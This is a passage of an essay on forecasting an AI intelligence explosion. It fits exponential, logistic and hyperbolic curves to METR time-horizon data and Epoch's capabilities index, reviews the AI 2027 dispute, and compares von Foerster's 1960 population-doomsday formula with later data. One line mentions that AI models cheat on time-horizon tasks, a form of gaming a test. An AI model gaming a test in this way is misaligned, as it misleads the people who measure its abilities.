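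In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's time horizons are much shorter on real research work than on METR's tests, and that the gap is widening. A constant ratio between the two wouldn't affect doubling times, but if the ratio is growing, the tests overstate how fast AI is improving at the work that would drive an explosion.

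### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since different models have taken different tests, Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together, using an equation that psychologists also use for exams and IQ tests:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent and a model two units above it scores 88 percent.

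The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7, then changed the scale and gave it 150. The index therefore has no meaningful doubling time. The gaps between models are more informative, but their relative sizes depend on assuming that scores on every test follow this particular curve. Another curve might fit the scores equally well and space the models differently.

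Like Elo, the index is roughly logarithmic. Suppose every doubling of software quality adds the same number of points. Exponential progress would then appear as a straight line, and an explosion as a curve that keeps getting steeper. In the worked example with a singularity after 16.65 months, the curve would be twice as steep by month 8 as at the start, and ten times as steep by month 15.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That ratio depends on the curve the index assumes, but not on its zero point or unit. The version of the index and the period measured also matter. OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's shows 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the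 Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The index has no maximum, but each of its tests has a maximum score. With α at 1, a model that moves from four units above a test's difficulty to five raises its score from 98.2 to 99.3 percent, and a few faulty questions could hide the gain. Epoch needs harder tests to tell strong models apart, and people usually design new tests to separate current models. If models began to improve faster than people could write tests, the index would lose precision just as an explosion was starting.

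Changes in the tests can also look like changes in the models. If scores on newer tests depend on ability differently than the equation assumes, steady improvement could appear as a steepening line. Adding data from more models wouldn't correct this, because the equation would still be wrong.

### Software efficiency

Software efficiency has more natural units. A researcher chooses a fixed result, such as a particular test score, and measures how much computation it takes to train a model that achieves it. If the amount falls from 10²⁴ operations to 2 × 10²³ in a year, efficiency has risen fivefold. Computation has a true zero, so ratios between amounts are meaningful, which makes efficiency the closest of the three measures to A in the standard equation. In a software explosion, the computation needed would halve at ever shorter intervals.

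Estimates of the improvement range from about 3 to about 60 times a year, or from a doubling every 7.6 months to a doubling every two months. If nothing else in the worked example changed, the singularity would come after 28 months at the slower rate and after 7.5 months at the faster one. But a forecaster who changed the growth rate would also have to re-estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find.

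Estimates vary in large part because people count different things. Estimates based on how well a model predicts text leave out later stages of training that make its answers more useful. Estimates based on test scores include those stages, along with any gains from training on material that resembles the test. Some researchers measure improvements in the leading developers' methods, while others measure how little computation a later developer needs to match an older model. The later developer may train on the output of a much larger model, and the total leaves out the computation used for that larger model.

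The size of the training run matters too, because a method may save a lot of computation on large runs and very little on small ones. Developers can also get the same score from less training by letting the model do more computation while it answers. They often keep the size of their training runs secret, so outsiders have to guess it.

Efficiency is hardest to measure at the frontier. When a model does something for the first time, nobody knows how much computation older methods would have needed to do it. Researchers can either extrapolate or wait until someone achieves the same result with less computation. In a fast explosion, direct measurements would therefore lag behind the newest systems.

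Ord adds that efficiency could rise without limit while other abilities stalled. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and he doubts that even unlimited computation would bring success on problems whose answers can't be cleanly rated. If other abilities did stall, efficiency and general ability would not be similar measures in his sense, and a singularity in one would not imply a singularity in the other.

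### Checks before reading the curve

Forecasters should use several measures that are likely to fail for different reasons. The time horizon and the Epoch index are a poor pair because both depend heavily on tasks that a program can score. If developers train their models harder on such tasks, both curves could steepen without a comparable gain in research ability. It would be better to pair one of them with a measure based on open-ended work that people score.

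The task set should also stay the same over the period being measured. If testers have to change it, they should run older models on the new tasks as well. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the estimates changed somewhat. Combining the old estimates for early models with the new estimates for later ones would have mixed those changes with real progress. Where the data allow, a user can also repeat the analysis on only the tasks in both sets.

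The measure needs enough room below its ceiling to show the predicted growth. Three doublings from a horizon of 12 hours lead to 96 hours, or twelve eight-hour working days. To measure a horizon that long, testers need tasks of that length and longer ones that the model still fails, preferably with measured human times. They also need to have these tasks ready in advance. If the doubling time kept shrinking from four months by 24 percent each time, as in the worked example, the horizon would reach 96 hours in a little over nine months, instead of the year it would take at a constant four months per doubling.

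Finally, the forecaster should fix the scale and the scoring rules before seeing the data. That includes saying whether the prediction is about the horizon or its logarithm, which result the efficiency measure holds constant, and how to count cheating. Without a rule for cheating, a believer could cite 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and a sceptic could cite 11.3 hours from the same test runs.

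## Comparing rival curves on AI data

Once forecasters have settled on a measure and a scale, they can fit several curves to the same data and see which does best. This is hard for AI because the data series are short. METR's enlarged task set covers only eleven models that were state of the art when they came out.

### Doubling times in METR's January table

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists old and new horizon estimates side by side. Six of the models with new estimates had a longer horizon than any earlier model in the list.

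| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | 6 November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

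The doubling times, fits and projections in this example are arithmetic on these figures; METR did not publish them.

Growth in the horizon appears to have clearly accelerated. From the first GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it doubled 4.1 times in 713 days, or once every 174 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled 2.4 times in 273 days, or once every 113 days.

The apparent speedup disappears if the calculation starts with the November version of GPT-4. The horizon had barely moved in the eight months between the two versions, so starting later shortens the climb to 60 minutes from 713 days to 476. The doubling time for that stretch is then 117 days, close to the later figure of 113.

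The last data point, Claude Opus 4.5, matters as much. If its true value were at the bottom of its confidence interval, the second doubling time would be 182 days and progress would have slowed slightly. At the top of the interval, the doubling time would be 76 days. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects all models. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that comparisons between models are therefore a bit more precise than the individual estimates.

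Newer data points don't solve the problem, because they are closest to the limit of what the task set can measure. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the publicly available tasks changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10 percent but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 40 percent, about three quarters of a doubling. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks.

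### Fitting four curves

A fit needs a definition of error. On a logarithmic scale, predicting 7 minutes for a model that manages 3.5 is as bad as predicting 640 for one that manages 320. In both cases the curve is off by one doubling. With H for the horizon and t for time, the four candidates are:

- exponential: log₂H = a + bt, a straight line on this scale
- two exponentials: two straight lines of different slope that meet at a break
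- hyperbola: log₂H = a − p·log₂(T − t), where T is the singularity date and p determines how quickly the doublings get shorter
- logistic: H = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m))), with a ceiling K that the curve is halfway to at time m

A standard formula gives the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors. For the hyperbola, one can pick a date T, fit a straight line to log₂(T − t), and repeat with other dates until the errors stop shrinking. The same kind of search works for the break and the logistic. The example here uses a ceiling of 40 hours, one working week.

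| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Typical miss (factor) | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 40-hour ceiling | 3 | 1.46 | 34 hours |
| Exponential | 2 | 1.45 | 210 hours |
| Two exponentials | 4 | 1.15 | 570 hours |
| Hyperbola | 3 | 1.37 | 320,000 hours |

All four curves pass through all six confidence intervals, but two years after the last data point, the highest is about 9,000 times the lowest. The hyperbola reaches 320,000 hours by then, around 160 years of full-time work, and goes to infinity the following June. The data constrain that date very loosely. Moving the singularity to March 2027 raises the typical miss only from 1.37 to 1.40, and removing it, which gives the exponential, raises it to 1.45.

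How well a hyperbola fits depends on its exponent p. The simplest hyperbola, with p = 1, typically misses these points by a factor of 2.6, because it stays too flat for too long and then shoots up. That may be why Kwa, West and colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted poorly in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon. With only 12 frontier models to fit, they chose the exponential because it explained at least 96 percent of the variation with two parameters. They also warned that a plateau is essentially impossible to predict before the data show signs of levelling off.

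The fit to the six points does keep improving as the ceiling rises, until the logistic becomes the exponential again. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, nevertheless found a logistic that had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025, because they minimised squared errors in minutes instead of logarithms. An error of 20 minutes then counts the same for a model with a horizon of 4 minutes as for one with a horizon of 160, so the newest models almost completely determine the curve.

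Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons, so the fit did not minimise errors in minutes. Their result also looks dated. A logistic reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. If theirs is steepest around mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes on the original task set, its ceiling would be little more than three hours. METR has since put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours on the same tasks.

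Ge and colleagues' broader argument doesn't depend on that fit. They also model the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for "reasoning", which means training models to work through a problem step by step before answering. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially if a new curve takes over as each old one flattens. Extrapolating an exponential fitted to such data means assuming that breakthroughs will keep producing new curves.

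### Extra parameters and shared errors

A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better even if it is wrong. One common correction is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k

Here n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A lower score is better. The BIC, a similar score, replaces 2k with k·ln n, which is a larger penalty when there are eight or more data points.

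Six models are too few to compare these curves by AIC. The AIC is −3.4 for both the exponential and the hyperbola, −1.2 for the logistic and −11.2 for the two exponentials, which would ordinarily be strong evidence for a break. But any break date between March and November 2023 fits equally well, because only one model, the first GPT-4, comes before the break. The two additional parameters in effect remove that model from the fit. The AIC also assumes many more points than parameters. A version for small samples divides by n − k − 1, where n is the number of points and k the number of parameters. If k includes the size of the noise, as it should, this is zero for the two exponentials, so the small-sample version can't be calculated.

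More attempts at the same tasks would add limited information, because a model's attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the attempts were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83 percent are. Models can also share measurement errors. If the tasks lasting a few hours are unusually easy for AI, the estimates for all the 2025 models will be too high. The last three models all lie above the exponential fit. This may reflect a real upward bend or a single quirk of the task set that affects all three, but the AIC treats them as three separate pieces of evidence.

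The four curves are a poor fit for one additional model, GPT-4o from May 2024. METR put it at about 5 minutes on the new tasks, with an interval from 3 to 10, while the curves give between 12 and 18 minutes for that date. But a month later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes on the old task set. A forecaster's impression of when growth sped up would therefore depend on which of these models they included.

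The early points are also weak because much of the jump from 5 minutes to 60 falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. But when they plotted their estimates of the models' underlying ability instead of the horizons, the points lay almost exactly on METR's curve after rescaling. They don't dispute that the growth in METR's chart is exponential, but they doubt that the chart strictly measures time horizons.

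### Three readings of METR's doubling times

METR's own estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting year.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had to use the old estimates in both columns for models from before 2023. If the 320-minute horizon kept doubling at the new-task rates for two years, it would reach 70, 255 or about 1,600 hours, depending on the rate.

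The table is consistent with steady acceleration, in which each doubling tends to be shorter than the last, but also with a growth rate that rose once and was otherwise constant. The three periods overlap, and those that start later include less of the slow early growth, so a single rise would be enough to make the doubling time fall from row to row.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, defends the step. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Once this training takes up a sizable share of developers' computation, it can't keep growing so much faster than the total, so the post predicts a slower pace again in 2026 or 2027.

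The shorter doubling times could instead largely reflect the choice of tasks and period. METR's new task set lowered the two GPT-4 horizons by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. That change alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change also partly explains the flat stretch between the two GPT-4 versions, since the horizon had risen from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes on the old tasks. Later starting years also leave fewer models to fit, and METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day doubling time.

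Jonas Moss tried to tell such readings apart with a more complex statistical model. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, he jointly estimated task difficulty and AI models' ability, and tested four paths for ability: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line gives a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for when the horizon reaches 125 years of human work, while one of the accelerating curves gives July 2028 to March 2032.

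Thomas Kwa of METR objected that Moss had used only the newer data, and that some of the curves would probably not fit the models from 2019 onwards. When Moss added the earlier models, the curves still scored nearly the same, although the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The scores may not be very sensitive to the trend, because Moss lets each AI model deviate from it. Even with a poor trend, the predictions of which tasks a model will complete can be good.

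### The 2024 break in Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a second series, with more models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. Because the index is roughly logarithmic, these lines correspond to two exponentials in the worked example.

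The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, 90 percent of the results had a speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold, and a break between March 2023 and August 2024. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact size or date.

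The AIC was 43.6 for the broken line and 48.8 for a single straight line, which Epoch converts into odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the break. With only 17 data points, the small-sample version of the AIC would reduce those odds to about 2 to 1. The resampling is more reassuring, since the broken line had the better AIC 90 percent of the time. But the analysis compared the broken line only with a single straight line, which a smooth acceleration would also have beaten.

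Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML. It judged each curve by how well it predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, two separate lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

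WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, showed no acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* likewise reports that a single curve with a doubling time of about five months fits well from June 2023 to February 2026. Epoch suggests that developers haven't concentrated their training on such tightly restricted problems. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

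The dates fit poorly with reasoning, an otherwise appealing explanation for a step. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch's index. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, places the start of METR's faster trend in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are already on it. Epoch's separate lines can fit this better than a single break date, because they allow both kinds of model to improve at the same time.

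Epoch's index and METR's horizon both depend heavily on automatically scored tasks, so their agreement is also weaker support than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a shared measurement artefact could explain the 2024 acceleration in both.

### Why a step is not a hyperbola

A single step in the growth rate and a hyperbola would both have produced faster progress after April 2024 than before. After the step, the doubling time would be constant again, whereas in a hyperbola it would keep shrinking.

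Suppose software quality had followed a hyperbola and the index was its logarithm. If the index rose by an average of 8.3 points a year up to April 2024 and 15.5 from then until December 2025, it would, by a rough calculation, be rising by about 40 points a year in September 2026 and reach infinity in the middle of 2027. Epoch's later figure for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year, which is far below what the hyperbola predicts and is what we would expect from a step up in the growth rate.

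This counts against that hyperbola. A much weaker one, in which each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last, could still fit a roughly steady rate over two years. A second step could also follow. Anthropic's version of the index has risen faster since October 2025, and Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Even two steps wouldn't establish a hyperbola unless the growth rate rose with capability as the equation requires.

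### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes an intelligence explosion within a few years. The group supported the scenario with a simulation of when AI could do the work of the best programmers. The simulation includes exponential growth in time horizons but gives considerable weight to a super-exponential version, in which each doubling takes less time than the previous one.

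That assumption has a large effect on the result. If the present doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 40 months in total. With a reduction of 5 percent they take 80 months, and with 15 percent about 27. The present horizon does not affect these totals. If a model that can do one-minute tasks and a model that can do 16-hour tasks had horizons that were now doubling at the same rate, both horizons would reach infinity on the same day. The starting horizon does matter if the doubling time stays constant. At four months per doubling, the first model would need about four and a half years to reach a month of working time, and the second a little over one year.

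The hyperbola fitted to METR's six models is a curve of this type, with each doubling taking 9 percent less time than the last. It fits slightly better than the exponential, but the two score equally after the penalty for the hyperbola's extra parameter. These data therefore neither rule out nor favor shrinking doubling times, so the case for them has to rest on an argument about why they should shrink.

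The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, attacked that argument in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main objections are that the case for super-exponential growth is conceptually weak, that the curve fits past data poorly, and that the authors gave no error bars for parameters that strongly affect the result. According to titotal, even the version labelled exponential was not truly exponential. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had experimented with the simulation before this critique and found the super-exponential option suspicious enough to set its probability to roughly zero.

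The AI 2027 forecasters had released an updated model on 8 June, eleven days before the critique appeared. titotal wrote that the update dealt with some of the objections but that most still stood. The forecasters conceded in reply that the model was imperfect, partly because they had had limited time, but still considered it the "least bad" one available. They thought it better to publish the reasoning behind their dates, flaws included, so that others could criticise it and build on it. They also regarded 2027 as a plausible date, not the median.

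Much of the disagreement is about what standard a model should meet before people rely on it. titotal wants either a strong theoretical justification or a good match with data, and objects to people basing life decisions on models with neither. Defenders of the forecast ask which better model those people should use instead. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a review of the exchange, finds that many of the specific disputes depend on how closely a forecast has to follow past data, and that titotal sometimes demands too much.

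titotal has the better case on the shape of the curve. Fitting past data is too weak a test to justify assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last, as Moss's four curves show, and choosing 5, 10 or 15 percent for the reduction moves the singularity by years. But the test is also too weak for a critic to establish that the curve is exponential. A forecaster who can't decide between the two shapes on the evidence should publish a separate date for each, along with the probability that the shape is right. Readers could then see how much of an early date comes from the data and how much from the assumption that doublings will keep getting shorter.

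## Testing growth models on data they were not fitted to

A close fit to past data is weak evidence for a growth model, because the forecaster chose the equation and its parameters after seeing those data. In a holdout test, the forecaster fits the model to part of the data and uses it to predict the rest. Extra parameters that improve the fit often make the predictions worse.

With time series, researchers usually repeat the test in steps so that each prediction uses only earlier data. They fit the model to an early stretch, predict the next observation, record the error, add that observation to the data and fit the model again.

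### A rolling test on METR's six models

METR's six record-setting models from January 2026 provide just enough data for two rounds of testing. The fits here are calculated from METR's figures and use the same exponential and hyperbola as before.

| Models used in the fit | Hyperbola's singularity | Next model | Exponential predicts | Hyperbola predicts | METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
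| First four, up to o3 | June 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.5 hours | no value | 3.6 hours |
| First five, up to GPT-5 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.0 hours | 16 hours | 5.3 hours |
| All six | June 2028 | | | | |

Fitted to the first four models, the best hyperbola reached infinity about six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it could not predict GPT-5's horizon. Fitted to the first five, it predicted a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 that was three times what METR measured and above METR's confidence interval. Yet it fitted those five models better than the exponential did. It typically missed by a factor of 1.33, compared with 1.50 for the exponential.

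Adding two models also moved the singularity date by three years. If the trend were truly hyperbolic and the data accurate, the date would not have moved. The first date depended heavily on o3, which had twice the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and came out only 51 days later. A hyperbola with a later singularity would have fitted the early models nearly as well and predicted better, so the test counts against the best-fitting hyperbola much more than against hyperbolas in general. Two successful rounds are also only weak evidence for the exponential.

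In a rolling test on old data, the forecaster knows how the series continued and may have picked an equation because it matches the later data, even if the computer estimates the equation's parameters from the early data alone. Only a forecast published before the data existed avoids this problem.

### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

Technology costs provide much longer series. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy and colleagues, 2013) used rolling tests to compare how well six equations predicted the costs of 62 technologies. The best predictor was Wright's law, in which every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time, came close behind.

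The two laws did almost equally well because production tended to grow exponentially. Cost then falls exponentially over time under either law, although the fall depends on experience in one and only on time in the other. A holdout test can't separate two explanations if their causes changed together throughout the data. It therefore couldn't separate the effect of spending on chips from the effect of using AI in research if both had risen together.

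Nagy and colleagues also measured how quickly the predictions got worse. They measured error on a logarithmic scale and found that its square root grew linearly with the forecast horizon, so each further year added more error than the year before.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) derived a formula for such errors in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast is

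V = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which pushes the forecast further off in the same direction every year.

With five past changes, the typical error is 1.1 times K one year ahead, 3.2 times K at five years and 10 times K at twenty. At twenty years, error in the estimated trend makes up four fifths of the squared error. When Farmer and Lafond tested a refined version on 53 technologies, the rescaled errors followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can use this to judge how large a departure from an exponential would be surprising.

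The formula assumes that the trend is exponential. If it is hyperbolic, forecast errors can grow much faster as the singularity approaches. For example, if a forecaster places the singularity of a simple hyperbola, C/(T − t), five years too late, the forecast will be 10 percent too low 50 years before the predicted singularity and 50 percent too low ten years before it. Five years before it, the true curve goes to infinity. Small errors in early tests are therefore a poor guide to the size of later ones.

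### The 1960 forecast of infinite population

One published hyperbolic forecast has now reached its end date. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

Animals in a confined space compete, so crowding slows their growth. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and join forces, and that a larger population might therefore be better at protecting its members. They let the growth rate rise with the population N:

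dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

This has the same form as the equation for software quality under full automation, with 1/k in place of ε. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical miss was about 7 percent, and the stated margin on the date was 5.5 years either way. With an exponent so close to 1, each doubling takes half the time that remains. (The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its own formula yields 0.50.)

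The paper includes a rough rolling test. According to von Foerster and colleagues, Charlemagne could have used the population evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is between an eighth and a quarter of the time then remaining, which seems impressively stable, but they chose the equation after seeing the whole population record.

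They were also reassured that they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last data point. That is true in calendar years, but the formula gives 4.8 doublings between year 0 and 1958, another 3.4 by the middle of 2020, and infinitely many after that.

Nobody can be sure how seriously von Foerster meant it. The date was his birthday, and the historian MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never wrote about demography again. The equation still makes definite predictions, which the table compares with estimates from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2024). The UN growth rates are averages over the surrounding ten years.

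| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Difference | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, UN | Singularity implied by UN growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | +12% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2028 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | +4% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2049 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | −12% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 2074 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | −72% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 2122 |

On these figures, population fell below the curve between mid-1993 and mid-1994. MacEachern puts the crossing at around 1993, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still above the curve in 1994. The disagreement is too small to matter, since revising the UN's estimates by 1 percent would move the crossing by about eight months.

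Population growth fell below the rate the formula predicted in the mid-1970s, but population itself stayed above the predicted level for almost twenty more years. It had grown faster than predicted during the 1960s and early 1970s, and the resulting lead of about 12 percent took that long to disappear. A test of population levels alone would therefore have detected the formula's failure much later than a test of growth rates.

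The last column gives the singularity date implied by the actual growth rate. On the fitted curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until the singularity, so dividing 0.99 by the actual growth rate gives the implied number of years remaining. The implied date would have stayed at 2026 if population had followed the hyperbola, and would have moved back one year every year if population had grown exponentially. It moved back about 21 years between 1975 and 1990 and about 25 years between 1990 and 2000, so growth had become slower than exponential.

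### What an observer could have concluded in 1975

By 1975, world population had already reached the level the formula predicted for early 1981. The gap was larger than the formula's typical error of 7 percent and pointed toward an earlier explosion. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists follow-up work that includes James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?", published in *Science* in 1975, and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. In 1987, population was still about 7 percent above the curve, but it was growing at about 1.8 percent a year, below the 2.5 percent given by the formula.

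Specialists at the time did not clearly recognise the turn either. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, the astronomer von Hoerner (1975) thought population growth was a much more serious problem than most people realised. A year later, the Harvard demographer Nathan Keyfitz calculated that the current growth rate would take the world from 4 billion people to about 15 billion by 2050. Others believed that population had already reached its ceiling, as Keyfitz (1977) reported in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*. Keyfitz's rate was a little under 2 percent a year, almost exactly what the hyperbola gave for 1975. A single year's growth rate could not have shown whether the rate was about to rise, stay constant or fall.

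The history of the rate was more informative. Under the formula, the rate should have climbed from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 1.9 percent in 1975. Instead, it peaked above 2 percent in the early 1960s and then fell to about 1.9. An observer could still have explained away the decline. China's famine had depressed world growth around 1960 and the recovery had raised it soon afterwards, so part of the decline was a return to normal. Estimates for the latest years were also uncertain, especially in countries without a recent census.

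Birth rates would have helped more. Women had about five children on average in the mid-1960s and about four by the late 1970s. The equation could not account for this decline, since its growth rate could only rise with population. A careful observer in 1975 could have concluded that the equation had predicted the population fairly well, that an ever-rising growth rate was in doubt, and that something outside the equation was pulling the rate down. It would have been too early to say that the hyperbola had failed. By 1990, the growth rate was a full percentage point below the equation's prediction, and the failure was clear even though the population was still above the curve.

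Comparing the hyperbola with rival forecasts would have been misleading for longer. In a *Science* essay in October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall found that the hyperbola had consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). UA.News reports that MacEachern extends the hyperbola's lead over most demographers into the 1980s. The hyperbola therefore did better than its rivals on a holdout test for two decades after the growth rate had begun to fall, partly because the rival forecasts were poor and partly because the size of the population still reflected earlier growth.

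The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). Birchenall likewise thinks that the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. For example, he says that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

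In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko refitted the population series with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that population first grew exponentially, with a time constant of about 3,000 years, then gradually accelerated and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The hyperbola for that last period has its singularity in 2030. Von Foerster's single law for two thousand years therefore seems wrong, though a hyperbola seems right from about 1700 until the 1960s, when falling birth rates broke the link between a larger population and faster growth.

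### Long-run population and output

The economist Michael Kremer offered a mechanism for the hyperbola in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and ideas spread to everyone. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, and the larger population then improved technology further. Kremer also let population growth fall once incomes became high enough, so his model could describe both the hyperbola and the departure from it, although he already knew about the departure when he wrote the model.

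Kremer's more impressive test didn't rely on the population series. It compared populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger landmasses should have become more technologically advanced. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa led, followed in order by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The theory predicts this order, but there are only five cases, and they differ in more than size.

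Other researchers looked at the whole economy, which could in principle keep accelerating after population growth stopped accelerating. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) explains the same history of accelerating growth with a series of exponential eras instead of a hyperbola. From the transitions to farming and to industry, Hanson tentatively suggested that another era might begin within a century and that output would then double in days. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the earlier speed-up factors of about 246 and 144 gives 9 to 16 days, which matches his suggestion.

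Hanson's model and a hyperbola predict different growth before an explosion. A hyperbola's growth rate climbs beforehand, whereas in Hanson's sequence it stays constant until a new kind of growth, too small to notice at first, overtakes the old one. Constant growth today would therefore count against an approaching singularity but would be almost no evidence about whether a new era is approaching. Hanson's forecast is also hard to test because it rests on only two transitions. Using one to predict the other allows only a single comparison, between speedups of 246 and 144 times, and another century without a transition would reveal little about whether the forecast is right.

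Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette also predicted a singularity, but with a different date. In *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices* (2001), they fitted accelerating curves to world population, economic output and stock-market indices, and found all of them compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. By 2001, population growth had been slowing for three decades. They interpreted the slowdown as a rounding-off of the singularity and a sign that the world had already entered the transition to a new regime.

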